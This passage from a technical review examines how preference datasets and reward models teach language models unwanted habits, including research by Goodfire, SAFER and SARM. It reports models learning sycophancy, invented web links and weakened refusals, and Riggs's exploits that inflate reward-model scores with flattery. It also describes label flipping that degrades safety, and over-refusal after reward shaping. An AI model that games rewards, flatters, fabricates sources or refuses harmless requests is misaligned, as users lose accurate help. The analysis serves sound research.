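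LMArena is also a public leaderboard, so the researchers recomputed its rankings with the same 1,000 labels flipped. The Elo ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's position on the leaderboard therefore depends partly on how often it fulfils requests that other models refuse.

### Asking a language model for the principles

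A language model can also look for patterns in preference data by reading it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, or constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) starts with the judgements and looks for the list of at most n principles that best allows a language model to reproduce those judgements.

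The procedure first shows a language model one labeled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, either voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant. By default, the procedure drops principles that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones.

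The language model may list its own preferences instead of those in the data. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled comparisons. Without a constitution (a list of principles), GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from half of them, it agreed with 61% of the other half, so the principles carried information from the labels. On the original data, some constitutions included principles favouring verbose or redundant responses, a known annotator artifact.

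Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF and ICAI on five datasets, using WIMHF's ten strongest features and ICAI's ten strongest principles per dataset. Controlling for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the label, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. When both lists went into the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, each method had eight significant predictors on its own, and in the joint regression all eight of ICAI's remained significant, compared with four of WIMHF's.

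ICAI's top ten principles for LMArena included neither the preference for unsafe responses nor the one for headings and lists. Its principles were generally broader, such as answering with "creativity and clarity". The 10% cutoff may explain why ICAI missed the unsafe responses, since only 8.8% of pairs contain an explicit refusal, but it does not explain why ICAI missed the formatting. Searching for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles and picked out suspicious ones by hand. One was a preference for numbered lists, which agreed with 62% of the LMArena labels it applied to. The language model could therefore generate a principle about lists, but the automatic ranking did not put it near the top.

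The comparison thus shows only that WIMHF's list was better than the list from one particular procedure for reading the data. A language model might still find the same things with a different procedure. Movva and colleagues cite another study that prompted language models, clustered their output and also found many unsafe labels on LMArena.

A list of readable principles also gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same ICAI principles, an LLM judge and a simple majority vote among the principles, and found that they agreed on only 73% of pairs. When two different language models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, while the same model agreed with itself about 81% of the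 time. Discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones using counterexamples raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78%, but raised the judge's accuracy only from 64.5% to 65.5%.

WIMHF avoids the first difficulty because a regression gives each feature an explicit weight and can predict labels without using the features' names. The names are still open to interpretation. GPT-5-mini checks them and applies them in the comparison across datasets, so a different model might produce somewhat different results.

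### Where the method stops

A feature can predict the label without being the reason for it. For example, people may choose responses with headings because the content in those responses also tends to be better organised. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. A correlation may be enough to predict what training might do, but deciding whether a label is wrong requires some idea of why the annotator chose it.

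Outside evidence can sometimes help. Kireyev used chat logs to estimate the effect of refusals, relying on the fact that a model may refuse a request once and fulfil a nearly identical one another time. This comes close to an experiment because chance partly decides who receives the refusal. A refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, and had no clear effect in the other six. So refusals themselves seem to put some users off, though leaving a conversation is not the same as voting against a response.

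Another option is to ask the annotators. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model suggest reasons for choosing either option, condensed these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and found a direction for each in an encoder's embedding space. After every choice, participants could confirm, remove or change the preferences the system had inferred. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these corrections could improve predictions of later choices. The method has not been tested in the same way on language model responses, where its dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. It also requires the annotators to be present, so it can improve new data but not explain a finished dataset.

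Feature names can also be misleading. On LMArena, the feature "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing" has an effect of only +1 point, even though responses with no sexual roleplay lose 14 points. The two features evidently respond to different pairs, but their names don't explain the discrepancy. Movva and colleagues advise treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

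WIMHF leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, so it cannot find a mathematics pair whose chosen solution is wrong. It also cannot find isolated labeling errors in other kinds of data, such as a misplaced click, because they leave no pattern for a regression to detect. A person still has to decide which of the systematic preferences it finds are unwanted.

Leaving out the prompt also makes the embeddings less predictive. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine the prompt with the responses raised their AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789. The general-purpose encoder therefore fails to capture much of what a model can learn from those labels. It also cannot show which of the listed preferences a particular model will learn or has already learned. To find that out, researchers have used SAE features of the model about to be trained and SAEs trained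 on the activations of reward models.

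## Predicting what preference training will teach

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own SAE features to predict what that model will learn from preference data. Before training, the team compared the features active on chosen and rejected responses, and predicted which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken. The team works with Goodfire, which announced the method as "predictive data debugging". Goodfire is building it into Silico, a commercial platform, so the company benefits if developers believe the predictions.

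### Why the labels can predict the change

DPO rests on a formula for the model that best balances reward against drift from the starting model π₀. Rearranged, the formula is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

so each response becomes more or less likely according to its reward. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts, such as politeness or refusal. If the concepts are independent, each one shifts the model on its own, and a concept that is more common in chosen responses should become more common in the model's output.

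They argue for that last step in words, but a short calculation supports it. Let f(y) be a feature's activation on response y. When 1/β is small, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and training changes the feature's average by

E*[f] − E₀[f] ≈ (1/β) · Cov(f, r)

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Now suppose an annotator compares two of those responses, a and b, and follows the Bradley-Terry model. The expected difference between the chosen and rejected responses is

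E[ f(y⁺) − f(y⁻) ] = E[ (f(a) − f(b)) · (2σ(r(a) − r(b)) − 1) ] ≈ Cov(f, r)

because 2σ(z) − 1 is about z/2 when z is small. The same covariance appears in both formulas. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which anyone can compute before training, is therefore proportional to the change that training should cause.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses contain a web address, and those responses earn 0.4 more reward. In half of all random pairs, exactly one response has an address, and that response is chosen 59.9% of the time. Addresses are then 9.9 percentage points more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. With β = 1, training raises the share of responses with an address from 50% to 59.9%, as the difference predicts. With β = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 99 points but the true rise is 48, so the difference predicts the direction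 of a change better than its size.

The calculation also assumes that the starting model wrote the responses. Most of the experiments break this assumption, because they use Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for OLMo 3 from other models' responses. In part of Dolci, a "delta learning" heuristic marks a stronger model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected, without anyone judging the responses.

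### Making the forecast

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. Features this narrow often capture only part of a behaviour, so the researchers grouped those that tend to fire together into 814 clusters.

For each preference pair, a feature scores +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average of its features' scores. For example, if six of a cluster's ten features score +1, one scores −1, and three score 0, the cluster's score is 0.5.

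To find where in the dataset a cluster is rewarded or penalised, the researchers sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the features active in either response. Since this sorting ignores the labels, a pair whose chosen response refuses can fall into the same group as one whose rejected response refuses. For each group, they then took each cluster's average score and subtracted its average in the rest of the data. This removes patterns that run through the whole dataset, such as longer chosen responses activating more features. They kept only the results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

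A second version groups the pairs by the features active in the prompt. This shows whether the data rewards refusals of dangerous requests or refusals of ordinary requests for advice, which an average over all prompts would mix together. In both versions, GPT-5-mini suggests names for the clusters, and a person can browse the pairs in each one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama model on Dolci's preference pairs with DPO. They had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after this training, and compared the observed change in each feature cluster with the predicted one. The version based on response features reached an R² of 0.9, so its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes. The version based on prompts reached 0.58. Its groups often make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change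 the model noticeably.

The paper gives no baseline for these figures. A forecast based only on differences in length and formatting might also score well, because both affect many features at once. The test prompts came from the training data, and the paper gives R² for only one model and one dataset.

Goodfire's announcement says the method has "an important advantage" over having a language model read the data, because the language model would have to guess what the trained model will learn. Neither the announcement nor the paper tests this claim. The features measure how the responses differ, so the conclusion that the model will learn those differences is still an inference.

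The number of false leads is also unknown. With 814 clusters and 512 groups, there are about 417,000 combinations, and a combination with no real effect has the same sign in both halves about half the time. Ranking the results by the smaller of the two effects should push most of these down the list. But Bhalla and colleagues do not report what share of the top predictions came true, and they chose their case studies for being "interesting and egregious".

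### Weakened refusals

One of the strongest predictions was that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests. In one pair, the user describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, in character, to find a dealer in an unnamed substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the Llama model also complied with a request it had previously refused, about an illegal weapon modification for a supposed novel.

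The problem was partly foreseeable, since other researchers had already found that Tulu 3's preference data rewards compliance and that DPO weakened OLMo 2's refusals. The new paper adds tests of several remedies on four models, three trained on Dolci and one, with 70 billion parameters, on Tulu 3's data.

The simplest remedy is to filter the data. The researchers had found the problem with an SAE, but they selected the pairs to remove with an ordinary probe, a refusal direction computed from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored furthest above the chosen one along this direction.

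Reward shaping keeps all the pairs and changes the loss to

L = −log σ( Δ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻) )

where Δ is the implicit reward gap from DPO, s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ is a negative constant. Suppose λ is −2 and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses, so that s⁺ − s⁻ = −1. The added term is +2. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, it cuts the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response is the one that refuses, the weight rises to 0.88. Reward shaping therefore changes how much each pair counts without reversing any labels.

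In the table, the first figure in each cell is the rate of harmful responses, averaged over several safety benchmarks. The second is the rate of compliance with harmless requests.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
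| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

Neither remedy reduced general ability much. DPO had raised average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks by 3 to 12 percentage points, and accuracy after either remedy was within about one point of the DPO level. With reward shaping, however, three of the four models complied with fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO. Goodfire calls the result a "Pareto improvement", meaning that safety and performance both improve, but that description doesn't account for this drop in compliance.

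Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping because, they argue, filtering can only stop a model from learning something. Yet filtering brought harmful responses well below the SFT level in three of the models, probably because Dolci also contains pairs that reward refusal, and these have more effect once the opposing pairs are removed. Filtering looks like the better choice for a developer who wants to avoid needless refusals. However, the researchers ran no control with randomly removed pairs, and where they tried several settings, the table shows only the best.

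The researchers also tried two remedies that make the model show the unwanted behaviour during training, so that training does less to instil it. One of them, inoculation prompting, asks for the behaviour in the training prompt and leaves the request out afterwards. It did not consistently improve refusals, so they dropped it.

Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations during training. The researchers first steered the chosen responses away from refusal, hoping the model would learn to refuse more strongly to compensate. This left the 70B model's rate of harmful responses at 17.9% and generally made the refusal direction less effective for later steering. When they steered the rejected responses instead, the 70B model's rate fell to 8.8%.

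### Invented links and other narrow behaviours

The prompt-based forecasts revealed a less familiar problem with requests for resources on sensitive topics, such as stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in healthcare. The chosen responses often listed web addresses, while the rejected ones named types of organisation or gave general advice. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had shown a similar preference for links that did not work, but here the researchers had not suspected the pattern before they found it.

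They then gave the Llama model 100 such prompts, extracted every web address from its answers and checked whether each one worked. The number of dead links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after. This count is only a rough measure of how often the model invented links, because a real page may block automated requests and a working link may be irrelevant.

The method found a real change in behaviour, but the pairs it identified were not the main cause. Removing every pair whose chosen response contained a web address, 3.75% of the dataset, reduced the count only to 354, so about 85% of the increase remained. Reward shaping at four strengths gave counts between 399 and 429. The other pairs may reward a general appearance of authority, which the model creates with links it could already write.

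Three other behaviours gave similar results:

- The model's praise for users who asked nonsensical physics questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and the strongest reward shaping lowered it to 1.80. Its sycophancy on general tests hardly changed, so those tests would have missed the problem.
- DPO made the model more willing to write a peculiar genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and their flatulence kills the fish. Removing the relevant prompts had no effect.
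- The model identified a benchmark from its description 25% of the time, up from 8%. Filtering gave 28% and reward shaping 23%.

Of the four narrow behaviours, only the reduction in dead links was statistically significant. Benchmark recognition may not be a flaw, because in the published examples users ask which dataset suits a research idea, and the chosen responses name the right dataset and explain why.

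### What else the remedies changed

The researchers could count formatting exactly. They tried to reduce bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes one at a time. Reward shaping worked well, as did token filtering, which removes only the relevant words from training. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Interventions based on SAE features were more selective, though they removed less of the formatting they targeted.

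Rewarding a trait too strongly can make a model less accurate. When the researchers used reward shaping to make the Llama model more playful, the weakest setting lowered its average accuracy by 0.3 points and the strongest by 10.7, and its score on a set of logic puzzles fell almost to zero. When they rewarded a poetic style only in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, average accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary DPO model's at every strength.

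The researchers also planted traits in 5% of the training data, including a habit of mentioning goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its benchmark answers. The remedies greatly reduced most of the planted traits. Goodfire's announcement presents this as proof that the method can find and fix a known flaw. The paper's experiment tests only the fixing, using directions built from examples of traits the researchers already knew about.

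### Ai2's account

In Ai2's article about the work (Ai2, 2026), Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main authors, says that Ai2's open training pipeline let the team change one component and compare the result with the official OLMo models.

Ai2's article is more cautious than Goodfire's announcement, since it says the method traced "part of" the safety problem to examples in Dolci. But Ai2 reports no tests of its own, so the article is not an independent replication. Ai2 also benefits from showing that open models are useful for research. The article says preference training made OLMo more likely to write the pond stories, but the paper's test of this used Llama.

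### Is a preference for style a flaw?

Two other studies used SAE features to examine what preference data mainly rewards. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a table linking features of the prompt to features that fire more often in chosen or rejected responses. The table records nearly the same quantity that Goodfire's forecasts rely on, but the DSPA team used it to steer a model as it writes, without any training. On Gemma-2-9B, suppressing the features associated with rejected responses raised the score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, from 4.39 to 5.02, compared with 5.05 for DPO. So some features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses do affect the quality of a model's answers, at least as scored by an LLM judge.

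The researchers then had GPT-5-mini classify the 50 features most associated with chosen responses and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. It classified 28 features in the first group and 34 in the second as discourse, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Discourse covers polite openings, requests for clarification and other ways of managing a conversation. Only 7 features in the first group and 5 in the second were about a subject, compared with 18 in the random sample. The selection method partly explains this, because it added up differences over all prompts and so favoured features that occur everywhere. A polite opening fits more prompts than a fact about chemistry does.

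In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma-2 models and trained a small add-on to turn SAE features up or down until the model preferred the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. In the 9B model, the share of active features concerned with style and formatting rose by 256%, while the share concerned with ethics, safety or honesty fell by 54%. Switching off the add-on's changes to style features raised the preference loss from 2.46 to 3.21, while switching off its changes to the ethics, safety and honesty features raised it only to 2.67, although there were more of those features.

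Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". But the add-on also cut the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 34.7% to 0.2% and its score on GSM8K from 76% to zero. Ordinary training with the same loss function left the GSM8K score intact. The experiment therefore shows that a model can satisfy these labels largely through style, but not that normally trained models do so. The comparison also has no category for whether an answer is correct or useful.

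The studies also differ on what the style signal is. Ferrao and colleagues' style features concern punctuation, lists and markup, but few of the features in Wedgwood and colleagues' audit concern that kind of structure. Both studies used Gemma-2 models and versions of UltraFeedback, so the difference probably comes from how they selected and classified features.

A strong style signal may also be an intended result of preference training. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts some of the intuitions behind this idea but not the reasoning. If the hypothesis is even partly right, style should be prominent in good preference data too, since a liking for direct answers or short paragraphs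 is a real preference that a model should be able to learn.

Style becomes a flaw when it suggests something untrue about the content. A web address, for example, implies that a page exists, whereas a table only arranges information. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by changing a response's style, keeping its content fixed, and asking annotators whether they still hold their preference. Neither study did this. The test hardly applies to the part of Dolci labelled by the delta learning heuristic, because a difference in style there may only reflect which model wrote the response.

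### What a forecast can miss

The forecast averages differences over pairs, so it can miss behaviour that arises only from a combination of examples. For instance, some pairs might teach a model to accept fictional framing, and others to give detailed technical instructions. Together they could make it provide dangerous instructions inside a story, even if no pair rewards that. The forecast can also miss behaviour that depends on earlier training. The researchers found far more of the odd fan fiction in the SFT data than in the preference pairs, and suspect that other fiction in the preference data amplified what the model had already learned.

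Models can learn behaviours that aren't visible in the training data, such as the malicious behaviour they learned from incorrect arithmetic. Bhalla and colleagues say this kind of generalisation is difficult for their approach. The SAE also captured only 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci, and it has no feature for a concept that the model doesn't yet represent.

The size of an effect also depends on the training settings. With the same data and the same reward for playfulness, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the loss of accuracy from 1.4 to 5.9 points. In its announcement, Goodfire promises to predict what "RL" will amplify, but all the experiments used DPO on a fixed set of responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses as it trains. A dataset collected beforehand doesn't contain those responses, and a behaviour the model picks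 up early can affect what it learns later.

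## Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

The forecasts in the previous section describe a model before preference training, so they cannot show what it will learn. A trained reward model provides more direct evidence because its scores reflect what it learned from the preference pairs, including their mistakes and artifacts. Researchers have used SAEs to find which features raise or lower those scores.

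### Early work

The earliest of these studies, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024), looked at tuned language models instead of reward models. It defined a "learned feedback pattern" as a change in a model's activations during tuning that makes it do better on the tuning task, and examined how closely these patterns match the feedback. In the main experiment, the reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4 for sentiment, so the correct value of every word was known. The researchers trained SAEs on the five layers that tuning had changed most, then trained a probe on the SAEs' output to estimate how positively the model represented each word.

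In three models with 70 to 160 million parameters, the estimates had the right sign for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones, but they hardly reproduced the order of the ratings. The best rank correlation was 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. People rated the word "precious" 2.7, but its estimate was −0.81. The method can't determine whether the model had not learned the word's value or the probe failed to read it.

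On models tuned with DPO on HH-RLHF, a simpler probe separated good responses from bad ones at least 99.9% of the time. However, another language model wrote both the good and bad responses, and an untuned model might represent them just as differently. If so, the probe's success is weak evidence about what the models learned from tuning.

Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined a real reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. An SAE trained on one layer of the reward model rebuilds each activation h at that layer as

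h ≈ b + Σ zᵢ fᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, fᵢ is the direction the SAE has learned for it, and b is a constant vector. Riggs's collaborator Jannik Brinkmann trained SAEs on six layers, with about 32,000 features in each, using web text and HH-RLHF conversations.

To measure a feature's effect on the score, Riggs removed it and let the remaining layers run as usual. This is called ablation, and the effect is

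effect(i) = r(h) − r(h − zᵢ fᵢ)

where r is the reward that the rest of the model computes from the activation. In one pair, ablating a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised the chosen response's reward from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's reward unchanged, because the feature was not active there. The feature had therefore cost the chosen response 1.23 points.

Ablating 32,000 features one by one is slow, so Riggs first estimated all the effects with attribution patching. For a small change, the effect is roughly zᵢ times the dot product of fᵢ with the gradient of the reward at that layer, so one gradient is enough to estimate the effect of every feature. Riggs averaged four gradients for accuracy, then ablated only the 300 features with the largest estimates.

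Riggs then used the features to write responses that exploited the reward model, scoring higher than they should. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised the reward. Telling the user "you're right" and admitting a mistake raised it much further, and also worked on questions about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. This second exploit resembles the flattery that annotators are known to favour. Ablating the features usually removed only part of the reward advantage. Riggs could not use the features for films and famous people to change the reward in new prompts, although they had seemed important.

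The reward model also penalised web addresses so heavily that a made-up one scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Riggs had not looked for the cause in the training data, but a commenter called nostalgebraist did. Among the HH-RLHF pairs in which only one response contained "https://", that response was chosen 199 times and rejected 940 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 chosen and 230 rejected. Bai and colleagues had noticed workers choosing responses with dead links, and some of the 199 pairs may be examples, but across the whole dataset the response with a link was rejected almost five times as often as it was chosen. The labels may be reasonable, since many of those links were probably invented, but the reward model seems to have learned to penalise links in general.

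Another commenter asked whether the SAE was needed, since someone could read the highest-scoring responses, notice that many contain "thank you", and test whether adding the phrase to other responses raises their scores. The commenter believed that AI companies already work this way. Riggs replied that features help isolate a cause, because rewriting a response to remove one property often changes others, such as punctuation, that also affect the score. That is a fair point, but Riggs did not compare the two approaches. The study also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, out of about 155,000.

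### Reading effects from the scoring head

In the last layer, ablation is unnecessary. A reward model normally ends with a scoring head, a vector w whose dot product with the final activation gives the reward. Substituting the SAE's version of that activation gives

r = Σ zᵢ (w·fᵢ) + w·e + constant

where e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Each feature contributes its strength times a fixed weight, w·fᵢ. A feature with strength 3 and weight −0.4, for example, takes 1.2 points off the score.

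The breakdown is more accurate when the term w·e is smaller. An SAE trained as usual can reconstruct most of an activation and still lose the small part that determines the reward. *IR³* (2026) addresses this by also penalising errors along w during training, so that the SAE uses its capacity for features that influence the reward.

Late layers are also where SAEs have worked worst. Riggs found that SAEs trained on later layers were less interpretable and less accurate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided training new SAEs by applying ones made for the base model Llama-3.1-8B to reward models built on it. These SAEs reconstructed activations accurately up to layer 9 of 32, but the errors grew by orders of magnitude after that. Training a model to score responses evidently changes its later layers too much for the base model's SAEs to work there.

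### SAFER: from features back to preference pairs

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a reward model's features to rank the pairs it was trained on. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. For each model, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, using web text first and then the preference data. In the second stage they used only the last token of each sentence, which tends to summarise it.

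To find the features that matter for safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses, giving h⁺, and over all the rejected ones, giving h⁻. The feature's contrast score is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02, although its ratio is the same, so C keeps rare features from dominating the list.

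GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 32 features that received a 5. When people rated 500 random features in the same way, more than 80% of their ratings were identical to GPT-4o's.

These ratings measure relevance, not whether a feature is good or bad. SAFER decides that from the sign of s, which depends on the labels it is meant to check. The top-ranked feature has a contrast score of 0.59, so it is more active in chosen responses, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. Perhaps it is active when a response discusses harm in order to refuse. SAFER finds pairs that go against the dataset's general tendency, so in a dataset that mostly rewards compliance with harmful requests, as LMArena does, it would count refusal features as unsafe.

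The final step scores each pair. Let A(y) be the total activation of the positive features on response y minus that of the negative ones, and |y| the response's length in tokens. Then

score = A(y⁺)/|y⁺| − A(y⁻)/|y⁻|

A high score means the chosen response is much safer than the rejected one, according to these features. A low score suggests that the label rewards the less safe response.

Shi and colleagues tested the ranking by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and, separately, by removing the lowest-scoring ones. They compared this with selecting pairs at random and by the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For the smaller model, they also compared it with ranking pairs by scores from GPT-4o-mini. After each change, they trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on safety, then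 on general chat.

| Reward model and selection method | 0.5% flipped | 5% flipped | 4% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original data: 92.3 / 89.4 | | | |
| Random | 93.2 / 91.9 | 92.8 / 84.1 | 93.0 / 91.1 |
| Reward gap | 89.9 / 88.8 | 77.7 / 57.5 | 92.8 / 88.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 / 87.2 | 91.9 / 76.8 | 92.6 / 89.4 |
| SAFER | 83.1 / 89.1 | 71.8 / 91.3 | 94.2 / 90.8 |
| 3B, original data: 94.9 / 89.1 | | | |
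| Random | 94.7 / 90.2 | 93.9 / 84.6 | 94.3 / 92.7 |
| Reward gap | 93.2 / 86.6 | 81.1 / 54.5 | 94.5 / 91.9 |
| SAFER | 86.9 / 90.8 | 75.1 / 90.5 | 96.5 / 90.9 |

Flipping about 510 labels chosen by SAFER lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by nine points, while the same number of random flips did no damage. When SAFER chose 5% of the labels to flip, safety accuracy fell by about 20 points in both models and chat accuracy was unharmed. Flipping the pairs with the widest reward gaps hurt safety less but severely reduced chat accuracy. The flipped labels were presumably correct, so this experiment shows that SAFER can find the pairs from which a reward model learns safety. That would help an attacker, but an auditor needs to find wrong labels, and only the removal experiment tests whether SAFER can do this.

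The gains there are small, at 1.9 and 1.6 points over the original data. Randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels raised the 1B model's safety accuracy by 0.9 points, so differences of about a point can be noise. The chosen settings may also have done well by chance. Shi and colleagues tried eleven variants of SAFER on the 1B model, changing the layer, the number of features and other settings. Safety accuracy averaged 92.9% across those variants and five removal rates from 2% to 10%, compared with 92.3% for both random removal and the original data.

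The paper's examples show why removal helps so little. In one pair, which scores −2.28, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The chosen response helps and the rejected one advises against it, so the label looks wrong. In another, a user asks for some rude things to say. The chosen response lists mild ones and the rejected one swears at the user. That label looks fine, but the pair scores −7.26, so SAFER would remove it first. In a third pair, which scores −1.39, a user asks about "poisoning" the atmosphere in a story. The chosen response gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses because poisoning is dangerous. Removing pairs like this removes evidence that needless refusals are bad.

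Flipping the labels on the pairs GPT-4o-mini selected hardly affected safety but lowered chat accuracy by 13 points. If it had selected pairs whose chosen response it judged much safer, flipping them should have damaged safety, so it was probably scoring something else, such as general quality. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model would do if asked about safety.

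Shi and colleagues also checked that one feature influences the score directly. When they multiplied its activation by five, the rewards of 20 chosen responses in safety pairs rose by 1.04 on average, compared with 0.02 for 20 chosen responses in chat pairs. The test was small and covered only one of 32 features.

### SARM: a reward model made of features

Three of SAFER's researchers also worked on SARM, a reward model with an SAE built in. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model and discarded every layer above it. They then attached a scoring head directly to the SAE's features, so the reward is

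r = Σ zᵢ wᵢ

with one learned weight per feature and no error term. The features are all the head receives, so the breakdown is exact. They trained the head and the remaining layers of the language model on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, keeping the SAE itself frozen.

Researchers can read and edit the weights. A feature that GPT-4o described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one it described as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080. Increasing the weight of one safety feature raised rewards for the correct responses to safety questions and left other rewards about the same.

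Interpretability did not seem to reduce accuracy. The largest version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2. An ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, from the team that assembled SARM's training data, scored 71.8%. Most of SARM's lead came from questions with several correct answers, where it scored 79.6% and the ordinary model scored 71.7%. SARM scored about three points lower on safety. Two smaller versions scored 62.5% and 64.2%, but the paper does not compare them with ordinary models of similar size.

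Accuracy fell to 68.4% when random weights replaced the trained SAE, so the SAE's features help. A more useful comparison would be the same shortened model with an ordinary scoring head, which would show whether the SAE itself raises or lowers accuracy. Without that comparison, the training recipe or the choice of layer could partly explain the result.

An exact breakdown can still mislead if the features are poorly named. One feature with a positive weight is called "ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Part of what Zhang and colleagues interpret as a reward for ethics may be a reward for polite endings. The SAE learned its features from web text, and preference training then changed the layers that feed into it. The Bradley-Terry loss does not keep a feature tied to one concept during that training.

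### Repairing the model and leaving the data alone

SAFER is the only one of these methods that scores individual training pairs. A commenter traced Riggs's features back to the data by counting phrases. An auditor could similarly use SARM to look for pairs that activate a suspicious feature, though the SARM paper does not try this. Other researchers use SAEs only to repair a finished reward model.

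SteerRM targets the preference for formatted text. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 responses with Markdown formatting and then strip out the formatting without changing the words. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference, and ablated them in six Llama-based reward models. On the hard set of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the wrong answer has better formatting than the right one, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average. On the easy set, where the right answer is better formatted, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, presumably because the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. When both answers had the same formatting, it fell by only 1 point, so the models' judgement of content was mostly unharmed.

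Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer did much more damage, leaving overall accuracy between 48% and 60%. But that is a crude way to remove a direction, and probe-based methods can do less damage. SteerRM's own features also transferred poorly in one case. The ten features found in one reward model greatly reduced the bias of the Tulu 3 reward model but lowered its accuracy on the easy set from 92% to 54%.

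*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zürich, concerns models that reverse a correct preference after a change that should not matter. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rephrased the words that most affected the reward, repeating this until the preference flipped.
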